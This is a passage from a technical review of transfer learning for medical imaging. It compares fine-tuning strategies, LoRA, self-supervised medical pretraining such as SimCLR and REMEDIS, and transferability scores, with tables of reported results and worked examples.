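For example, suppose the severity of a disease is the sum of two signs, a + b, and pretraining has produced the ideal feature, h = m₁a + m₂b, with m₁ = m₂ = 1. The network predicts severity as v × h, and v starts at 0. No patient at the training hospital shows the second sign, so training never changes m₂.

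Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the prediction right for every patient. Full fine-tuning raises v and m₁ together until v × m₁ = 1. With very small steps, m₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends at m₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The network is still right about the first sign, but a patient elsewhere who has only the second sign, at strength 1, gets a prediction of 0.79 instead of 1. If full fine-tuning had started from the probe's v = 1, the error would have been zero and neither v nor m₁ would have changed.

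Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on everyday photographs, drawings and satellite images. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping full fine-tuning early didn't close the gap, even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the stopping point. In one test on animal photographs, training the output layer first reduced the change in features on familiar images by a factor of about 17.

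The argument applies only when the pretrained features are good and the test images differ greatly from the training images. Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the two test sets that closely matched the training data, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were weaker. The final features of an ImageNet-pretrained network may be similarly weak on scans. If they contain no information about a lesion, training the output layer first doesn't give the network a better starting point.

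### The argument on medical images

Davila and colleagues trained three convolutional networks from ImageNet weights on eight medical tasks, which gave 24 comparisons with full fine-tuning. They tried three learning rates and ran each experiment three times. Their published count scores skin lesions by accuracy, although calling every lesion harmless would be 98.2% accurate. The last column recounts the results using AUC for that task:

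| Method | Beat full fine-tuning, published count | Recount with AUC for skin |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer first, then everything | 14 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Unfreezing from last block to first | 11 | 11 |
| Auto-RGN | 10 | 12 |
| L¹-SP | 7 | 9 |
| L²-SP | 7 | 8 |
| Unfreezing from first block to last | 5 | 6 |
| Linear probing | 2 | 3 |

Unfreezing from the top worked better than unfreezing from the bottom, as one would expect if the late layers fit medical images worst. Training the output layer first helped ResNet50 and DenseNet121 in 12 of 16 published comparisons, but VGG-19, an older and much larger network, in only two of eight. Some of the ResNet50 results:

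| Images | Training images | Measure | Full | Probe only | Output layer first | Auto-RGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | 360 | Accuracy | 70.0 | 62.5 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| Upper-arm X-rays | 587 | Accuracy | 85.1 | 79.3 | 85.1 | 74.7 |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 2,522 | Accuracy | 95.9 | 90.3 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| Wrist X-rays | 3,267 | Accuracy | 79.5 | 75.5 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Skin lesions | 26,160 | AUC | 73.5 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 84.3 |
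| Chest X-rays | 64,540 | AUC | 87.7 | 79.9 | 87.5 | 88.0 |

Except on skin lesions, training the output layer first changed these scores by little more than a point. This is similar to the 0.6-point average gain on familiar images in Kumar and colleagues' study. The breast tissue test had only 40 images, so each image accounts for 2.5 points. On that test, Auto-RGN raised DenseNet121's accuracy from 67.5% to 75.0% but lowered VGG-19's from 69.2% to 52.5%.

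The skin result looks like the damage that Kumar and colleagues describe, since full fine-tuning scored 12 points below a probe of the original features. The training set had 26,160 images but fewer than 500 melanomas, so the network had few examples of the disease to learn from. But VGG-19 did better with full fine-tuning (AUC 83.2) than with a probe (70.2).

Davila and colleagues tested only on images from the original datasets, so they didn't test the prediction about unfamiliar images. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites an experiment that did, using brain tumour slides and a pathology network called UNI. Frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of UNI did about equally well on local slides, but a linear probe on the frozen features did better than full fine-tuning on slides from elsewhere. This supports the argument in the case of a network pretrained on tissue,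 whose features probably suit the task better than ImageNet features do.

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted a small version of DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabeled photographs, to outline polyps, breast lesions on ultrasound, and skin lesions. For polyps and breast lesions, most of the benefit of adaptation came from training only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its sums. On all five polyp test sets, three of them from outside institutions, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in Dice while training 2.7% of the parameters. Adapting the features therefore helped, but a small change was enough.

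Kutlusan and Li also compared the adapted transformer with convolutional networks trained from a random start. The transformer had higher Dice scores on all eight outside test sets. On familiar images, with the full training data available, it was no more accurate than the convolutional networks and missed small lesions more often. The eight outside sets are not fully independent, because one polyp set repeats images from another and two skin sets come from the same archive as the training images.

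### How much does fine-tuning close the gap with medical pretraining?

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, compared six transformers pretrained on medical images with two general ones, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text. The tasks were to detect and outline collapsed lungs and to detect enlarged hearts and outline the heart on chest X-rays. The table gives the best medical network in each row:

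| Task | Pretrained layers | Best medical | DINOv2 | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (AUC) | Frozen | 0.964 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.965 | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Enlarged heart (AUC) | Frozen | 0.945 | 0.842 | 0.866 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| Collapsed lung, outline (Dice) | Frozen | 0.433 | 0.242 | 0.308 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.476 | 0.321 | 0.426 |
| Heart, outline (Dice) | Frozen | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
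| | Fine-tuned | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.958 |

Fine-tuning did not narrow DINOv2's gap of more than nine points in detecting collapsed lungs. About two thirds of its gap remained in detecting enlarged hearts, and about four fifths in outlining collapsed lungs. The gap shrank from 0.052 to 0.007 in outlining the heart, which is a large and obvious structure. SigLIP2 caught up more than DINOv2 on every task.

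These figures probably understate what fine-tuning can do. Li and colleagues trained the pretrained layers at a learning rate of 0.0000001, a thousandth of the output layer's rate and a hundredth of the low rate Juodelyte and colleagues used. They chose this rate to preserve the pretrained features, but it also limits how much training can change features that are unsuitable for medical images.

The networks also differed in image size and design. Ark+, the best network for collapsed lungs, received images of 768 by 768 pixels. DINOv2 received images of only 224 by 224, a resolution that can erase the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. RAD-DINO is a closer match for DINOv2 because the two networks are the same size and RAD-DINO learned from X-rays by a similar method. Its AUC was 0.915 frozen and 0.924 fine-tuned, which roughly halves the nine-point gap, although its images were still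 larger than DINOv2's.

Part of the medical networks' lead may also come from shortcuts. On small collapsed lungs with a drain visible, frozen Ark+ detected about 94% of cases and DINOv2 84%. Without a drain, the figures were 48% and 58%. There were only 138 such cases, too few to rank the networks, but Ark+'s higher AUC doesn't mean it was better at finding the cases a doctor could most easily miss. SegFormer, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained from random weights, outlined both structures as well as the best pretrained networks did.

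### Low-rank adaptation on small and large datasets

The two most direct comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning disagree. Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues (2026), in *MoPET*, tested DINOv3 on 12 datasets from the MedMNIST collection. Average accuracy was 88.97% with LoRA and 86.50% with full fine-tuning. Their results for individual datasets suggest that size matters:

| Images | Training images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LoRA |
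|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Retina | 1,080 | 55.3% | 65.2% | 66.8% |
| Skin lesions | 7,007 | 81.2% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Blood cells | 11,959 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Bowel tissue | 89,996 | 96.1% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

On the three smallest datasets, even linear probing beat full fine-tuning. However, Doerrich and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold for LoRA but kept an earlier study's training procedure for full fine-tuning. A lower learning rate for full fine-tuning might have reduced its overfitting on small datasets.

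*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse on three chest X-ray collections with 78,000 to 153,000 training images. LoRA's AUC was 1.3 to 5.1 points lower than that of full fine-tuning for every combination of network, starting weights and dataset. The gap was 2.1 to 4.1 points for ConvNeXt, including versions that started from ordinary ImageNet weights. Frozen features from a DINOv3 network with seven billion weights also did worse than fully fine-tuned networks about one-eightieth its size.

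The same study shows that enlarging the input images, a simpler change than a new fine-tuning method, can help as much. A ConvNeXt with ImageNet weights improved from 79.8 to 81.5 on the NIH chest X-rays and from 79.5 to 81.6 on CheXpert when the input grew from 224 by 224 pixels to 512 by 512. Replacing the ImageNet weights with DINOv3's at the larger size added less than a point. The gains from enlarging were largest for small lesions and findings defined by a boundary, which fits the concern that shrinking an image erases signs of disease. But each pass through the data took about three times as long, and increasing the size further to 1,024 by 1,024 helped in only two of 15 tests.

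### Choosing by the amount of data

With tens of thousands of labelled images and many examples of each disease, full fine-tuning is the best starting point, and the order in which the layers train makes little difference. With only a few thousand images, training the output layer first is a sensible default for ResNet50 or DenseNet121 and takes little extra computing. This approach suited ImageNet weights better than RadImageNet weights in Juodelyte and colleagues' replication.

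LoRA is worth trying on a transformer when only a few hundred images are available. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) cites a study of cell images in which LoRA consistently beat linear probing, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A linear probe is still useful for checking whether full fine-tuning has damaged the features.

There are exceptions, so the number of images is an unreliable guide. On 587 upper-arm X-rays, full fine-tuning beat linear probing with all three convolutional networks. In a CT outlining experiment cited in the review of foundation models, LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning with one labelled scan and slightly better with ten or thirty, although its advantage on small datasets would suggest the opposite. Kutlusan and Li found that the amount of adaptation a network needed depended on the kind of image.

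Results for partial unfreezing conflict even for the same network. The review cites two experiments with RETFound, the retinal model: unfreezing the top four blocks raised AUC from 0.987 to 0.997 in one, but unfreezing the last two lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 77.1% in the other. Across 473 studies with controlled comparisons, the review found no consistent ranking of freezing the network, updating part of it, low-parameter updating and updating all of it.

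A team therefore has to compare two or three methods on its own images, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The comparison should also include images from a second hospital, because two methods can perform equally well at the first hospital but differ at the next. Only 173 of the review's 705 studies were confirmed to have tested on independent outside data.

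## Does further pretraining on medical images close the gap?

Further pretraining on medical images usually improves on pretraining with everyday photographs alone, by about a point on most chest X-ray tests and by more on skin photographs and tissue slides. The network first learns from everyday photographs, then from many medical images of the same kind as the target images, and finally from the labelled scans. The second step usually needs no labels, so it can use the many hospital images that lack reliable ones.

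### Contrastive learning step by step

Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications*, tested this recipe on skin photographs and chest X-rays. They used SimCLR. This label-free method is called contrastive because, besides matching two altered copies of an image, the network must tell them apart from copies of other images. Each training step works like this:

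1. The program draws a batch of N images and alters each one twice, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. This gives 2N copies.
2. The network turns each copy into a list of features, h.
3. Two extra layers convert h into a shorter list of 128 numbers, z.
4. The program compares every two copies by the cosine of the angle between their lists, written sim.
5. It adjusts the weights so that each copy becomes more similar to its partner and less similar to the other 2N − 2 copies.

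For copy i and its partner j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ)],

where the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose a batch has two images, and one copy has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and of 0.2 and 0 to the two copies of the other image. With τ = 0.5, the fraction is 4.95/(4.95 + 1.49 + 1) = 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. With τ = 0.1, the same similarities give a loss of only 0.003, so training concentrates on the images that the network still confuses.

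This is the same softmax cross-entropy that networks use to learn ImageNet's labels, except that the partner copy replaces the correct class and the other copies replace the wrong ones. Contrastive training therefore rewards the network for telling apart two vases, or two pairs of lungs, which training with a shared label would not. But it also pushes apart images of two patients with the same disease, because it has no label showing that they belong together. The network also learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, so Azizi and colleagues did not blur chest X-rays, thinking that blurring could hide the local texture that reveals disease.

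### Several photographs of one condition

Patients often send several photographs of a skin problem, taken from different angles, in different light or even of different parts of the body. Azizi and colleagues' variant, multi-instance contrastive learning (MICLe), takes the two copies that should match from different photographs of the same patient's condition. If a patient has only one photograph, the method makes two altered copies of it as usual. The loss stays the same, but the network learns to ignore real changes in viewpoint and lighting as well as artificial ones.

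The pairing doesn't use the diagnosis, but it assumes that both photographs show the same condition. Azizi and colleagues applied MICLe to 15,340 cases from which they had already removed patients with several skin conditions. A hospital couldn't remove those patients from an archive that has no diagnoses. Photographs of one patient also share a skin tone and often a background, so the network could match some pairs without using signs of disease.

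### Results on skin and chest images

For the medical stage, Azizi and colleagues used 454,295 skin images or the CheXpert X-rays without their labels. They then fine-tuned every layer to recognise 26 skin conditions, plus a class for all others, or five chest conditions. The table gives accuracy for skin and AUC multiplied by 100 for X-rays:

| Pretraining | Skin conditions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
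| ImageNet, labels | 63.4% | 76.3 |
| ImageNet-21k, labels (larger network) | 68.5% | 77.2 |
| ImageNet, no labels | 66.4% | 76.7 |
| ImageNet, then medical images, no labels | 69.4% | 77.3 |
| The same, then MICLe | 70.0% | not tested |

All the results except the ImageNet-21k network's come from a wide ResNet152 with 233 million weights. The full recipe raised accuracy on skin conditions by 6.7 points over labelled ImageNet pretraining. SimCLR training on skin images contributed less than half of that gain, about 3.1 points, and it added only 1.9 points when the second stage was shorter. Pretraining on the ImageNet photographs without their labels added 3.0 points, and MICLe added 0.6.

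On chest X-rays, the full method improved performance by one point. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k's labels scored within 0.1 points of the full method, so using more photographs and a larger network helped almost as much as using unlabelled X-rays.

The full recipe's advantage on skin images was larger when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the labelled cases, the full recipe reached 58.0% accuracy and labelled ImageNet pretraining reached 47.3%. The full recipe needed about 30% of the labelled cases to match what labelled ImageNet pretraining achieved with all of them.

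### Tests at unfamiliar hospitals

A larger study by an overlapping Google team, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, applied a similar recipe to six tasks and named it REMEDIS. Its first stage used labels, and the photographs came from Google's JFT-300M instead of ImageNet. The medical stage used SimCLR. The researchers then fine-tuned each network at one set of clinics and tested it on images from elsewhere or from later years, without any further training. The scores are top-three accuracy for skin and AUC for the other tasks, multiplied by 100:

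| Task | Test images | ImageNet labels | JFT labels | JFT labels, then medical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | Australia and New Zealand | 73.8 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| Swelling of the central retina | Australia | 68.5 | 71.8 | 73.1 |
| Five chest conditions | US, second hospital | 78.6 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Austria | 75.7 | 79.1 | 87.6 |
| Bowel cancer survival | Same centre, later years | 64.9 | 66.4 | 71.2 |
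| Breast cancer on mammograms | US | 70.0 | 71.1 | 72.5 |

The last two columns both start from JFT weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of the medical stage. That stage added 0.8 to 1.4 points on four tasks, but 8.5 on lymph nodes and 4.8 on bowel cancer survival, the two tasks that use tissue slides. Those two tasks also used an ordinary ResNet50, while the other four used the much larger ResNet152, so network size may explain part of the difference. The survival test had only 168 patients.

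The medical stage clearly reduced the drop in score from familiar to unfamiliar images on only two tasks. The drop shrank from 12.5 points to 7.8 on lymph nodes and by 1.3 points on mammograms. On the other four tasks, it changed by half a point or less, because scores rose about equally on both sets of images.

Further pretraining on medical images still helped after the researchers trained each network on all the labelled images from the new setting. The gains ranged from 1.0 point on chest X-rays to 6.1 points on the retinal task, which had only 2,524 local training images.

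### How many labels does it save?

The REMEDIS study also measured how many labelled images from the new setting the network needed to match a JFT network trained on all of them. It needed an estimated 67% fewer for skin, 83% fewer for chest X-rays, 86% fewer for bowel cancer survival, 91% fewer for mammograms, 93% fewer for the retina and 94% fewer for lymph nodes. For lymph nodes, pathologists would label about 16,900 fewer slides, saving 2,812 hours and $385,000 by the study's estimate.

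*Robust and efficient medical imaging with self-supervision* (Azizi and Culp, 2023) describes the savings as 3- to 100-fold, but its task-by-task figures correspond to about 3- to 17-fold. Its appendix also says that REMEDIS matched the baseline on chest X-rays and mammograms without any local labels, but the reported scores contradict this. On chest X-rays, REMEDIS scored 79.8 without local labels, while the JFT network scored 82.5 with all of them.

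A real hospital would probably save less labelling than Azizi and colleagues reported. They chose the training settings using all the local training labels and a separate labelled validation set, then reused those settings in the tests with fewer labels. A hospital that labelled only a few images couldn't tune its network this way. The chest X-ray validation set alone had 17,723 images.

### What the second stage costs

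SimCLR needs many images and a lot of computation. The medical stage of REMEDIS used about 207,000 skin images, 2.3 million retinal photographs, or 50 million patches from tissue slides. Training ResNet50 for 1,000 passes through 200,000 images took about 24 hours on 64 cores of Google's TPU chips, or about 1,500 core-hours. The largest runs took about 150 hours on 256 cores, or about 38,400 core-hours.

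A team needs to do this further pretraining only once for each kind of image. Azizi and colleagues used the same pretrained pathology network to analyze lymph nodes and to predict bowel cancer survival. Google has also released REMEDIS weights for chest X-rays and pathology, so other teams can go straight to fine-tuning.

### Is ImageNet still needed?

If a hospital has enough images for medical pretraining, it could start that stage from random weights. Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues tested this with ResNet50 and labelled chest X-rays. Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues pretrained on the NIH or CheXpert collection, starting either from random weights or from ImageNet's, and then fine-tuned the networks on other tasks. Some of the average scores, with AUC and Dice multiplied by 100:

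| Pretraining | Tuberculosis (AUC) | Collapsed lung, outline (Dice) | Five chest conditions (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6 | 67.9 | 87.1 |
| NIH X-rays | 96.3 | 68.9 | 87.4 |
| ImageNet, then NIH X-rays | 98.5 | 69.5 | 87.1 |
| CheXpert X-rays | 97.1 | 69.3 | – |
| ImageNet, then CheXpert X-rays | 97.3 | 69.4 | – |

(The task with five conditions uses CheXpert itself, so pretraining on CheXpert wouldn't be a transfer.)

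Pretraining on ImageNet and then on the NIH collection closed about two thirds of the gap between the tuberculosis score from ImageNet alone and a perfect 100, although that test had only about 130 X-rays. Starting from ImageNet weights added 2.2 points on tuberculosis when the second stage used the NIH collection, but only 0.3 when it used CheXpert, which has about twice as many images. For collapsed lungs, the gains were 0.6 with NIH and 0.1 with CheXpert.

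In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024, revised conference version 2025), Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues tested label-free medical pretraining more widely, using eight methods on 11 MedMNIST datasets. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features. Starting from ImageNet weights gave better features than a random start on all 11 datasets. For networks pretrained on each of the datasets, the average relative gain in accuracy ranged from 1.9% for pneumonia on chest X-rays to 13.2% for retinal cross-sections.

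Most of these datasets are small, and the main experiments used images of only 64 by 64 pixels. In a follow-up on abdominal CT at 224 by 224 pixels, starting from ImageNet weights raised accuracy on other datasets by just 0.8%. Networks pretrained from random weights on three combined abdominal CT datasets also did about as well as networks pretrained from ImageNet weights on only one.

ImageNet weights are still a sensible starting point for a team that has enough images for medical pretraining, because they are free and reduce the amount of medical pretraining needed. Their benefit shrinks as that stage gets longer or uses more data. In Azizi and colleagues' skin experiments, networks that started from ImageNet were ahead after 150,000 steps of pretraining, but their lead had narrowed by 450,000.

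Bundele and colleagues also compared two networks first pretrained on ImageNet, one with labels and one without. After further pretraining on medical images, the two produced features of similar quality (p = 0.25 across 44 pairs of method and dataset), though the result can't exclude a small difference. If ImageNet's labels do bias a network, further training on medical images seems to remove most of the effect on accuracy, even when the final features stay frozen.

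### When further pretraining does harm

Further pretraining on medical images can also overwrite useful features, as chest CT pretraining apparently did in Krones's chest X-ray experiments. Performance can also drop, though by less, when the pretraining images are the same kind as the target images. Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then NIH X-rays did no better on the five chest conditions than those pretrained on ImageNet alone, and slightly worse than those pretrained on NIH X-rays alone. They suggest that the NIH collection was too small, with 75,000 images compared with 200,000 in the target dataset.

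In the 2021 study by Azizi and colleagues, further pretraining on chest X-rays raised the average AUC but lowered the AUC for fluid around the lungs, from 86.4 to 85.8 in the wide ResNet152 and from 86.4 to 86.0 in a wide ResNet50. Both drops were larger than the usual variation between runs. For each architecture, the networks compared differed only in the X-ray stage, so that stage may have removed something that helps to detect this condition.

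Starting medical pretraining from ImageNet weights doesn't consistently help a network recognise images unlike those it trained on. A clinic might want such a warning when someone submits the wrong kind of scan. Bundele and colleagues measured how far an image's features f lie from the average features μ_c of each class c:

D(x, c) = √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)).

Σ is the covariance of the features, so a given difference adds more to the distance in directions where familiar images vary little. An image far from every class is probably unfamiliar. ResNet50 networks trained by SimCLR and three other methods detected unfamiliar images better when they started from random weights than from ImageNet weights. On the smallest datasets, however, ImageNet weights tended to help. The unfamiliar images came from other datasets, often of another organ or type of scan, so the test doesn't show whether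 a network would detect subtler differences between images from two hospitals.

### Changing the photographs

Another approach is to make the photographs more like scans before the first stage of pretraining. In 2018, Xie and Richmond converted ImageNet to greyscale and pretrained Inception-v3 on it. The network recognised ImageNet's categories almost as well as one trained in colour. After fine-tuning on chest X-rays, it was more accurate than the colour version and faster, because a grey image has one channel instead of three. The labels stayed the same, so the improvement came from narrowing the domain gap. As with RadImageNet, the lack of colour would be a drawback for skin lesions and stained tissue.

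Teams that want to pretrain on a larger set of photographs may not need a private one. In the REMEDIS study, starting from the public ImageNet-21k was competitive with starting from the private JFT-300M on skin conditions.

### Choosing a source in advance

With so many pretrained networks available, fine-tuning them all is expensive. A transferability score tries to predict which will work best from a single pass of the labelled target images through each network. One example is LEEP, which Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues proposed in 2020. It measures how well the network's guesses about its original classes predict the new labels:

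LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log Σ_z P(y_i | z) θ_z(x_i).

Here θ_z(x_i) is the probability that the network assigns to ImageNet class z for scan x_i, and P(y | z) is the proportion of scans in the target data with diagnosis y, weighting each scan by θ_z(x_i).

Suppose a network can label images only as "vase" or "leopard", and half of the scans show disease. It gives each diseased scan a probability of 0.8 for "vase", and each healthy scan 0.8 for "leopard". Diseased scans therefore account for 80% of the total probability given to "vase". For a diseased scan, the predicted probability of disease is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The predicted probability that a healthy scan is healthy is also 0.68, so LEEP is log 0.68 = −0.39. If the network gave every scan the same probabilities, the score would be log 0.5 = −0.69. A higher score therefore means the everyday categories happen to separate the diagnoses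 better.

Transferability scores such as LEEP have worked well on photographs, but Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues tested seven on three medical applications in 2023 and found none that reliably predicted performance. One likely reason is that LEEP and similar scores are calculated before fine-tuning. The ranking of the two transformers that Palés Huix and colleagues compared reversed after fine-tuning, so even a perfect measure of the frozen features would have led to the wrong choice.

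Juodelyte's thesis proposes a score that combines the quality of a network's existing features with its gradients on the target task, which indicate how readily it can adapt. In tests on medical images, the score predicted the best pretraining source more accurately than existing scores. But a score computed before training can't account for the training settings, which can change the ranking of sources, as they did for ImageNet and RadImageNet on thyroid ultrasound.
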